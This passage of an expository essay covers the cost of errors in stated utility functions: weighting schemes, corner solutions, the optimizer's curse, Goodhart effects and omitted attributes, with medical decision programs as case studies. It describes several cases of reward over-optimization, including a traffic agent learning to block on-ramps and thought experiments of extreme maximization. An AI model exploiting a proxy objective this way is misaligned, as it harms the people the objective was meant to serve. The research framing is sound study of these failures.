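| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
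| E | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The two attributes have a correlation of 0.94, and reversing the weights doesn't even change the order. But A dominates all the others, so nobody needed a utility function to choose it. Now suppose the list is this one instead, with a correlation of −0.94:

| | Space | Location | Utility at 0.6/0.4 | Utility at 0.4/0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
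| G | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| H | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| I | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| J | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The agent takes G with the first pair of weights and I with the second. If 0.6/0.4 is correct, an agent with reversed weights gets 0.59 instead of 0.66, and an agent with equal weights takes H and gets 0.64. So an error of 0.1 in each weight lowers utility by 0.02, and an error of 0.2 lowers it by 0.07, which is close to the square law. Utility is still fairly flat near the maximum, although the tenant ends up in a very different apartment.

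McClelland's main example works the same way, with a continuous range of options whose two scores satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1. If the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights lose 10% of the attainable utility and reversed weights lose 40%. Across all the options, the equal-weight scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the correct ones, but correlations exaggerate the damage here because the agent needs only one good option. The loss grows when the trade-off is closer to one-for-one. On a nearly straight frontier, equal weights lose 11% even if the correct weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and 47% in the worst case.

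Newman's (1976) *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* gives a similar example with 24 real cars, which the Automobile Club of Southern California had rated on eleven attributes, several of them negatively correlated. The club's own weights gave a Volvo 68 points and a BMW 59. Equal weights put the BMW first, 87 to 86. McClelland calculates that choosing the BMW over the Volvo loses 13% by the club's weights.

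Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from the Denver police's choice of handgun ammunition. The police wanted a bullet that would reliably stop someone from shooting back, and their opponents wanted one less likely to cause serious injury. Since the two sides couldn't agree on weights, the researchers Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on both counts, and the city council accepted it. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. McClelland points out that, whatever the weights, only three of the 80 bullets could rank first. Someone whose correct weight on stopping power was 0.7 would get a utility of 0.70 from their best bullet but only 0.45 from the one chosen with equal weights. Both are right, because equal weights found an improvement that everyone could accept, but people with strong views on either side could have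 done better by their own standards.

Changing the weights can leave the top-ranked option the same even when no option is dominated. In *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, Stillwell and Edwards (1979) reanalyzed seven plans for desegregating Los Angeles schools, which Edwards had evaluated on 144 measures. None of the plans dominated another, yet the same plan came first under every weighting method they tried, including equal weights.

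### Getting the order right

McClelland found that losses stay small on a moderately curved frontier if the weights are in the right order. When the correct weight on one of two attributes is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 achieves at least 95% of the attainable utility. Stillwell and Edwards therefore suggest asking people only to rank the attributes. With five attributes, the simplest version assigns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from most to least important, then divides each by 15 to get weights from 0.33 down to 0.07.

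They cite an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver, with five attributes and correct weights in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1. Scores from equal weights had a correlation of 0.75 with the correct scores among 1,000 options, but only 0.51 among the 100 options that no other option dominated. Weights in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1, which are also far from correct but are in the right order, gave correlations of 0.97 in the full set and 0.96 in the smaller one.

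*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* tested how well several weighting methods predicted 70 people's choices between pairs of options. On average, equal weights did clearly worse than the other methods, which did about equally well. This suggests that it is worth asking people some questions to set the weights, but that the choice of method matters less.

But people can also get the order wrong. In the swing-weighting example, price should have moved from last place to first when the $31,000 car joined the list, but someone who ignored the ranges would have left it last.

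### What the result needs

If the utility function is additive, there is a limit to how much wrong weights can cost. Suppose the agent picks option y using the entered weights vᵢ, when option x is best under the correct weights wᵢ. Since the agent preferred y, the entered weights must score y at least as high as x. It follows that

loss = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two options' scores on attribute i. The last step holds because all scores lie between 0 and 1. In the apartment example each weight was off by 0.2, so the loss could not have been more than 0.4, and it was in fact 0.07.

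This limit is reassuring only if the errors are moderate and no important attribute is missing. Leaving out an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the error is at least as large as the attribute's correct weight. The limit also assumes that every option scores within the range the analyst had in mind.

The square law also requires that payoffs change smoothly and that some options be close to the best one. If F and J were the only two apartments, changing the weight on space from 0.6 to 0.51 would cause no loss, but changing it to 0.49 would cause a loss of 0.17. With only a few options, most small errors don't change the choice, but one that does can cause a large loss.

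A short list of options is also safer because the loss comes close to the limit only if some option does extremely well on the overrated attributes and extremely badly on the underrated ones. A very large set is more likely to contain such an option.

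## When does a small error lead to an extreme choice?

Suppose an agent must divide 100 units of money between parks and libraries. Its utility function is 0.51x + 0.49y, where x is the amount spent on parks and y the amount spent on libraries. Each unit adds slightly more utility when spent on parks, so the agent spends all 100 there. If the correct weights are 0.49 and 0.51, it should have spent everything on libraries. An error of 0.02 in each weight has moved the whole budget from libraries to parks, but the town still gets a utility of 49 instead of the maximum of 51.

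The loss is much larger if parks and libraries have diminishing returns. If the correct utility function is √x + √y, the best division is 50 each, which gives a utility of 14.1. The agent still spends everything on parks and gets 10. This loss comes from the shape of the agent's function rather than its weights, since an agent that maximized 0.51√x + 0.49√y would spend 52 on parks and 48 on libraries and lose only 0.003.

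Economists call a choice like "everything on parks" a corner solution. If a utility function is a weighted sum of quantities that share a fixed budget, it always has a maximum at a corner, because if it is worth moving one unit from libraries to parks, it is worth moving the next one too. The weights only determine which corner, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same behavior as 0.99 and 0.01. A town official who read the first pair as "about equally important" would probably expect a roughly equal split.

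### Overrating the winner

Errors also matter more when an agent picks the best of many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options whose correct utilities are all zero. The agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the highest, which is usually too high. On average, the agent overrates its choice by 0.85, and with 30 such options it would do so by about 2.0.

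The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others. If the three correct utilities are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) When they are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07 on average.

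An agent can be disappointed by an option and still have chosen well. Suppose the options' correct utilities also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Then, on average, half of a high estimate is correct utility and half is error.

| Options | Estimate for the best-looking one | Its correct utility | Overrated by | Best utility available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
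| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

An agent that searches a million options makes a larger error in estimating the value of its choice than an agent that searches ten, but it still ends up with a much better option.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate toward the average before choosing. In this example the agent should halve every estimate, which makes its forecasts accurate on average but doesn't change its choice. The choice can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. An estimate of 3.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the agent should take the second option. The curse arises whether the errors are in the utilities or the probabilities, so the agent can't tell from disappointment alone which were wrong.

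### Heavy-tailed errors

In the table above, searching more options keeps improving the choice because large errors are as rare as large utilities. This stops being true if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, and the correct utilities are still normally distributed.

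| Options that score at least | Average correct utility, normal errors | Average correct utility, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |

With heavy-tailed errors, being more selective eventually makes the result worse. An option can reach a score of 20 with an error of at least 20 and a utility of at least 0, or with an error of at least 17 and a utility of at least 3. The first combination is about 230 times more likely, because errors of at least 20 are not much rarer than errors of at least 17, but utilities of at least 3 are much rarer than utilities of at least 0. So the highest-scoring options mostly have ordinary utilities and very large errors.

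*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors that are independent of the correct utilities. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the correct utilities, then as the required score rises, the average correct utility of the selected options falls back to that of an option picked at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and the correct utilities have no upper limit, the average rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which further optimization lowers the correct utility instead of just failing to raise it.

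Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In a counterexample that Kwa and colleagues give, only options with utilities between −1 and 1 have any error, and those errors are normally distributed. The very highest scores all belong to mediocre options, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of utility. They also tested two reward models, programs trained to score a language model's answers, and found scores that looked light-tailed. They suspect that optimizing against such models still goes wrong because the error depends on quality.

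An additive utility function whose scores all lie between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors in its weights or scores, which is why the loss in the previous section had a limit. The danger is greater with attributes that have no natural maximum, such as profit. Capping them removes the heavy tail but may introduce a specification error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its designers capped the reward.

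### When an omitted attribute shares a resource

Leaving an attribute out of the utility function can do more damage than any of these errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose utility function scores only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level, and all of them draw on a shared resource, so once the resource runs out, raising one means lowering another. The agent keeps increasing its stated utility for as long as it can.

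If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on a listed attribute and get a higher score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7 (invented values), for a total of 16. The agent's utility function covers only revenue and engagement quality. If the agent raises both at the same rate while diversity and well-being fall together, the total rises to 20, where all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, where revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at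 a floor of 0. Someone who saw only the rise to 20 would conclude that the utility function was working well.

The main theorem is that for any level of utility, however bad, complete optimization will leave the person below that level if the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous stated utility function that rises with each listed attribute, so choosing better weights doesn't help. The theorem requires that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than the given level. Diminishing returns ensure this, given some technical conditions.

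Each assumption is needed:

- **A shared resource.** If the agent can improve the listed attributes without touching the others, the gains in stated utility can be real gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for an agent that holds every omitted attribute constant and correctly scores the rest.
- **A low floor.** If the law guarantees a decent minimum of well-being, the damage stops there.
- **Diminishing returns, or something with the same effect.** If the person's utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 100, moving everything from y to x costs nothing, however low y goes.
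- **Complete optimization of a fixed function.** The recommender would have done well if someone had stopped it at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep improving the outcome by regularly changing which attributes the agent scores, provided that the agent moves slowly enough and wastes nothing.

Budgets, attention and time are shared resources, so the first assumption is often realistic. The assumption of unlimited harm is less realistic, because many attributes can only fall to a level that is bad but not catastrophic.

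### Unforeseen maxima and extreme solutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument without a resource model. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, breaks the mistake into steps. A programmer thinks of several policies, sees which one scores best on the stated utility, and checks that it is also good by their own standards. But the agent searches a larger set of policies and finds one the programmer never considered, which scores higher and is much worse by those standards.

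The article's example is a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for finding better ways to compress its sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, and would then compress to almost nothing.

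In *Edge instantiation* (2016), Yudkowsky adds that such maxima tend to lie at extremes. When Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, Yudkowsky objected that the most smiles would come from filling space with microscopic smiley faces. Maximizing the number of smiles pushes the size of each one to its minimum. Yudkowsky credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this isn't obviously true in general, but is likely when the system is maximizing or minimizing something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem gives one set of conditions under which it must happen.

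Capping the utility function may not prevent extreme behavior. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more machines that keep refilling the cauldron. The expected gain is only 0.0009, but the utility function includes no penalty for flooding the workshop.

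These thought experiments assume an agent that can find and carry out such plans. Yudkowsky considers the problem much less severe for less advanced agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in a mathematical model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a stated reward causes a catastrophe unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the correct one. But in the same model, for any amount of information, some stated reward containing that much lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the status quo.

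### Over-optimization in Markov decision processes

MDPs have corner solutions too. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, where the weights are the rewards and later steps count for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. As with the town's budget, a change in the rewards either leaves the agent at the same corner or moves it to another, where the policy may be very different.

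A small error in an MDP's reward function can have a large effect because the agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step. Suppose a robot gets a single reward of 1 for finishing a job, and its designers enter 0.02 per step for waiting when they should have entered 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which is more than the reward for finishing, so the robot never finishes the job.

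In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often stronger optimization of a stated reward lowers the correct reward. They generated small artificial Markov decision processes, including grids and trees, and drew two reward functions at random for each. One served as the correct reward, and they mixed it with the other in varying proportions to produce stated rewards. They then solved for each stated reward at increasing levels of optimization, from nearly random behavior to nearly exact maximization. The experiments yielded 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the correct reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

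In their geometric explanation, the agent can at first move straight toward a higher stated reward, which also raises the correct reward if the two are reasonably similar. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and the correct reward may then fall. Such drops are less likely when the two rewards are more alike. Karwowski and colleagues prevented every drop by using a known limit on how different the rewards could be to stop the optimization early, but this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure counts drops of any size and comes from random rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often designers' reward functions fail.

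Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used more realistic simulations, with agents that learned by trial and error. They call a stated reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the correct reward in the situations that some ordinary "base" policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, the correct reward was the negative of total commute time and the stated reward was average speed, and the two correlate when people drive normally. But the agent, which controlled a few of the cars, learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely while everyone else waited.

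The table gives the median correct reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −930 is better than −2,280.

| Simulation | Flaw in the stated reward | Base policy | Trained on stated reward | Trained on correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | Puts insulin cost ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
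| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four cases, the agent would have done better keeping the base policy than optimizing the stated reward. Laidlaw and colleagues then penalized the agent for visiting situations and taking actions that were rare under the base policy. One such penalty, at its best-performing strength, improved the traffic result to −1,150 and the glucose result to −47,600, both better than the base policy. This supports their explanation that the harm came from situations where the correlation no longer held.

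### What decides how much an error costs

Whether an error is cheap or costly depends on four things.

| | Usually cheap | Potentially very costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | A limited set that people have looked through | A huge set with options nobody considered |
| Tails of the error | Light or bounded, and unrelated to correct utility | Heavy, or concentrated on poor options |
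| Omitted attributes | Unimportant, or beyond the agent's influence | Important, and competing with listed attributes for a resource |
| Shape of correct utility | Similar to that of the stated function | Strong diminishing returns that the stated function lacks |

The number of options matters mainly in combination with the other three factors. A million options did no harm when the errors were normal and independent, but a longer list makes it more likely that heavy-tailed errors or omitted attributes will affect the choice.

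A larger set of options also makes some disagreement between the stated and correct rewards almost unavoidable. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a stated reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the correct reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results as follows. When an agent has a continuous range of policies, the only unhackable stated rewards are trivial ones and ones that rank all policies correctly. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable rewards exist under a mild condition. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic. For example, the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on parks and libraries are hackable, and using them loses the town 4% of its utility.

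A reader may be able to predict from a utility function's shape that it will lead to a corner solution, but can't tell from the function how its errors are distributed.

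## Did medical expert systems act as clinicians' stated utilities implied?

Around 1970, Anthony Gorry of MIT developed a program that chose tests and treatments for acute renal failure, the sudden loss of kidney function. A kidney specialist supplied its utilities, and Gorry compared its decisions with those of specialists. Later medical programs took their utilities from a pathologist or from intensive care doctors, and some more recent ones base their scores almost entirely on whether the patient survives.

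### Acute renal failure

The program considered fifteen diseases. After each new finding, it updated their probabilities and worked out the best treatment on the evidence so far. It then checked whether any test would improve the choice of treatment enough to outweigh the pain, risk, expense and time involved. If none would, it recommended the treatment. Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, explains that the specialist gave the utilities by answering questions much like the standard gamble. The probabilities also came from expert opinion.

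The program made the same decisions as specialists in over 90% of the test cases (*Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*, an earlier account, gives about 90%). Gorry also tried the program with the judgments of two specialists. It agreed more closely with the specialist whose judgments it was using than the other specialist did. This is fairly good evidence that people's stated numbers can predict their choices. But the judgments included probabilities as well as utilities, so the specialists may have disagreed about the facts rather than about what mattered.

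Gorry thought the evaluations were strongly biased in the program's favor. The diseases were few and rigidly defined, and the medical tests and treatments suited a program that searches through its options. Gorry had earlier used the program to diagnose bone tumors and congenital heart disease. Those problems were even easier in one respect, because tests were so cheap that their number and sequence hardly mattered.

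Most of the program's failures came from outside its utility function. One patient had acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys, with severe high blood pressure, which is unusual in that disease. The program made the correct diagnosis and chose the same treatment for it as the physicians did, but only the physicians also treated the blood pressure. Gorry also points out that the program needed changes because blood in the urine, an important sign in renal failure, means little in a patient with a catheter. Both problems were errors in the program's model, so knowing its utilities would not have revealed them.

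Each problem was easy to fix, but Gorry doubted that the fixes would ever end. Some would also have made the utility function harder to interpret. Gorry describes setting probabilities or utilities to whatever values would make the program reach a conclusion that a physician could reach more directly. A utility adjusted this way no longer records how good or bad an outcome is, although it looks like one that does. Gorry decided that decision analysis works for small, well-defined choices but can't be the sole basis of a general assistant for kidney disease, so he moved on to a program that accepted if-then rules from experts.

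### Pathfinder and the price of a micromort

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on the diagnostic program Pathfinder in 1983. A pathologist examines a lymph node under a microscope and enters the features that are present. Pathfinder then calculates the probability of each of more than 60 diseases and suggests what to look for next.

Pathfinder's utility function assigns a value to each combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist diagnoses. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) argues that these values should reflect the patient's preferences, because a pathologist only provides information. But Nathwani, the project's expert pathologist, supplied them because he knew the consequences of each misdiagnosis. At first his answers differed from what a typical patient would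 want. Experts like to distinguish between diseases that have the same treatment and outlook, because this helps research. They also find wrong diagnoses embarrassing and worry about lawsuits. To remove these biases, Nathwani imagined that he had each disease himself.

The entries had to cover everything from two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to a missed cancer. Money is a poor scale for this range. If somebody would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, simple multiplication implies that they would accept certain death for $10 million. Ronald Howard had proposed a model in 1980 that avoids this conclusion. In it, the price of a risk is proportional to its size only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000, and above some level no payment is enough.

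Howard's unit for small risks is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani said how much he would pay to avoid various chances of death, and his median answer implied $20 per micromort, or $20 million per life, in 1988 dollars. His answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two. But most of the risks he was asked about, which ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, were larger than those for which Howard's model makes the price proportional.

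Nathwani valued minor outcomes by stating how much he would pay to avoid them. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics are equivalent to 5 micromorts and have a utility of 0.999995. For major outcomes, he imagined being offered a magic pill. In one case, he would have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, which his pathologist had mistaken for mononucleosis, a harmless infection that can look similar. The pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p. As in the standard gamble, the utility of his situation is 1 − p at the value of p where he is indifferent between taking the pill and refusing it.

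A common scale lets the program compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. Suppose a patient has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having syphilis and the harm from antibiotics is 5 micromorts. Treatment is then worthwhile if it would spare a patient who has the disease more than about 5,000 micromorts.

With about 60 diseases, the utility function needed about 3,600 entries. Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups with identical treatments and outlooks, which reduced the number to 36², or 1,296. He and his colleagues then built many of these entries from parts, such as the harm of delayed treatment or unnecessary surgery. This avoided more than 80% of the remaining questions, leaving fewer than 260. The work still took about 60 hours, longer than the 48 hours they had spent building the first version of Pathfinder's probability model.

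### What the 53 cases tested

Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of the program that used the same utilities. Pathfinder 1 wrongly treated features as independent of one another once the disease is known, and Pathfinder 2 corrected this.

A community pathologist entered the features she saw in 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Nathwani read her lists of features and gave his own disease probabilities, which served as the gold standard. For each case, the researchers found the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, first using the program's probabilities and then using Nathwani's. The program's loss was the difference between the two diagnoses' expected utilities, both calculated with Nathwani's probabilities.

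Pathfinder 1 matched the gold-standard diagnosis in 47 cases and Pathfinder 2 in 50. Pathfinder 2's average loss was 16 micromorts, which was 300 lower than Pathfinder 1's, a difference worth about $6,000 per case at Nathwani's price. Since the loss is zero whenever the diagnoses match, Pathfinder 1's six mismatches must have had an average loss of about 2,800 micromorts, a 0.28% chance of death. At a combined wage of $400 an hour, the 40 extra hours spent on Pathfinder 2 would pay for themselves after three cases. If patients valued a micromort at $2, the gain would be only $600 per case, and recovering the cost would take 27 cases.

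These averages come from very few cases. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For the difference between Pathfinder 2's remaining loss and Nathwani's loss of zero, the figure was 12.5%. Heckerman and Nathwani consider this strong evidence that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as Nathwani. That seems too generous, because a test with three mismatches could easily miss a real difference. They acknowledge that the program could not have outscored Nathwani, whose own probabilities were the standard.

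The test also could not reveal a wrong utility. Wrong probabilities could lead the program to a different diagnosis from the gold standard, which would register as a loss. But both diagnoses and the loss itself depended on the same utilities. If Nathwani had greatly underrated the harm of unnecessary chemotherapy, both calculations would have favored Hodgkin's disease too often, and the recorded loss would have been zero wherever they agreed.

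Nathwani also rated the two versions' probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them. Pathfinder 2 scored about one point higher, a difference that would arise by chance 0.7% of the time. Heckerman and Nathwani think the ratings were more sensitive than the utilities because experts object to diagnostic errors whether or not the errors matter to the patient. If they are right, the ratings reflect the professional bias that Nathwani had tried to keep out of the utility function by imagining himself ill.

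### Why Pathfinder did not name a disease

The finished program could have recommended the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, but its builders didn't allow it to. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani report in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that the recommendations could change significantly when they replaced utilities suitable for one patient with those suitable for another.

Their example is a patient with a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. Treating Hodgkin's late lowers the chance of survival, but the treatment is harsh and likely to leave the patient sterile. The table adds invented losses, in micromorts, and assumes that doctors treat whichever disease the pathologist names.

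| | Has Hodgkin's (0.1) | Has mononucleosis (0.9) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose Hodgkin's | 150,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Diagnose mononucleosis | 400,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The best diagnosis for this patient is mononucleosis. If another patient doesn't want children and rates unnecessary treatment at 20,000 instead of 50,000, the expected loss from diagnosing Hodgkin's falls to 33,000, and Hodgkin's becomes the best diagnosis even though the tissue is the same. The treatment threshold, the probability of Hodgkin's above which a patient should be treated, is 0.17 for the first patient and 0.07 for the second.

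An agent that used Nathwani's utilities to diagnose both patients would act as its stated utility function implied, but the function would be wrong for at least one of them. Heckerman and colleagues considered eliciting utilities from every patient but concluded that this would take far too much time and money. Researchers have since tried many ways of including patients' preferences in medical models, most often for cancer and heart disease. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, a 2025 review, concludes that defining preferences as utilities makes them clear but risks oversimplifying them.

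Pathfinder could still recommend which feature to look for next, because these suggestions depended much less on the utilities. Heckerman and colleagues compared them with those of a version that had a very crude utility function, which scored 1 if the true disease and the diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. In this informal comparison, the two versions often made similar suggestions, possibly because the value of a suggestion also depends on how informative the feature is and how much it costs to observe. So the 60 hours of work on the utilities may have made little difference to the only recommendations Pathfinder gave.

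Even for these recommendations, Pathfinder took a shortcut by calculating the value of each observation as if the pathologist would make a diagnosis immediately afterward. If two features are informative only in combination, neither looks worth observing on its own, and the program may stop too soon, which would be a solver error. Heckerman and colleagues hadn't measured how often this happened, but Nathwani was almost always impressed by the program's questions.

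### Whose preferences should set a ventilator?

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Doctors have to balance several harms when they choose its settings. High pressure can injure the lungs, but too little ventilation lets carbon dioxide build up and makes the blood acidic. Too much oxygen is toxic, and too little harms the organs.

*The design and implementation of a ventilator-management advisor* (1993) describes VentPlan, a program that recommended settings for four ventilator controls. It turned a patient's diagnoses into probabilities for physiological quantities, then used a mathematical model of the patient's heart and lungs to predict the effects of different settings. It ranked the predicted effects using a multiattribute function that specified physicians' preferences.

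But physicians don't all have the same preferences. In *Variability of preference toward mechanical ventilator settings*, ten Danish intensive care clinicians and a computer program each recommended settings for the same ten simulated patients. The clinicians then ranked and classified all 110 recommendations. They all saw the same data and the same predicted response to each change, so they had less reason than usual to disagree about the facts. Their preferred oxygen levels, breath sizes and breathing rates still differed significantly, and so did the pressure, blood acidity and blood oxygen that would have resulted. A program that perfectly reproduced one clinician's preferences would therefore have recommended settings that surprised some of the others.

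*Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes the Beacon Caresystem, a commercial ventilator advisor that makes the preferences behind its advice visible. The program fits physiological models to the patient's measurements and uses the models to predict the effects of possible settings. It gives each harmful effect a penalty, adds up the penalties and searches for the settings with the lowest total. Because these may be far from the current settings, it recommends only a step in their direction. After the clinician makes the change, it waits 5 to 20 minutes before giving new advice.

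Rees and colleagues call the sum "unweighted", but the shapes and sizes of the penalty functions still set the trade-offs between harms, so the term doesn't imply that clinicians would consider all the harms equally important. Doubling every penalty for high pressure would have exactly the same effect as doubling a weight on pressure. Readers may find the trade-offs harder to spot in penalty functions than in a list of weights.

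The same penalties can also lead to opposite advice. Rees and colleagues reanalyzed data from 95 patients. In simulation, the program calculated that the best level of pressure support was 6 units for a patient receiving 8, and 7 units for another receiving 6. For one extremely ill patient, it calculated that the current settings were optimal even though both the pressure and the blood acidity were severely abnormal, because improving one would have made the other worse. This result would have alarmed a clinician who expected the best settings to produce normal readings, even though the calculation contained no error.

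To help clinicians understand such cases, the program displays the penalties along the axes of a hexagon. A spike in one direction means the current settings cause too much of one harm, and the advice is usually to move the other way. A balanced shape means the program finds no better compromise. The display shows how the trade-offs work out for one patient at one moment, which the general penalty functions can't show. Rees and colleagues identified recurring shapes in the data, but they didn't test whether clinicians understood them or made better decisions with them. They also note that "optimal" settings are optimal according to the program's models and may not be the best for the patient.

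### Costs and rewards over a course of treatment

Some treatments must be planned over months or years. In 2000, Milos Hauskrecht and Hamish Fraser published a POMDP for treating ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply. The model chooses between investigating further, treating the patient and waiting, using costs set by hand. A reader can tell from the costs which procedure is the most unpleasant or expensive, but not which one the model will recommend first.

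The "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, has a much simpler reward function. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It receives a reward of 100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and nothing along the way. This function is easy to understand, but it is not enough to predict a dose, because the doses also depend on the effects that the program estimated from hospital records. In response, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments it suggested for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best ones.

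A reward for survival alone also leaves out what a patient's life is like afterward. Suppose one treatment saves 80% of patients but leaves half of the survivors with permanent kidney damage, while another saves 79% and leaves them healthy. An agent that scores only survival picks the first, but many patients would pick the second. For them the agent has a specification error, even though they would probably agree that survival matters most.

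VentAI, a program that learned to choose ventilator settings from patients' records, also receives −100 if the patient dies within 90 days. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation in critical care* describes two patients who died, a 46-year-old man with kidney failure and an 82-year-old man admitted to a cardiac surgery recovery unit. Over 72 hours, clinicians changed the first man's ventilator settings 16 times and the second man's 5 times. VentAI would have changed them 23 and 25 times, and its own scores for the two patients were +96 and +98.

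If survival is worth 100 and later rewards count in full, those scores correspond to survival chances of 98% and 99%. But nobody treated either man with VentAI's settings, so the scores are estimates, and they may well be too high because of the optimizer's curse. Also, if clinicians usually reserved certain settings for patients who were already recovering, the records would link those settings to recovery even if they didn't cause it, and the program could recommend them for patients who were dying.

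## What happened when public bodies ranked options by a published formula?

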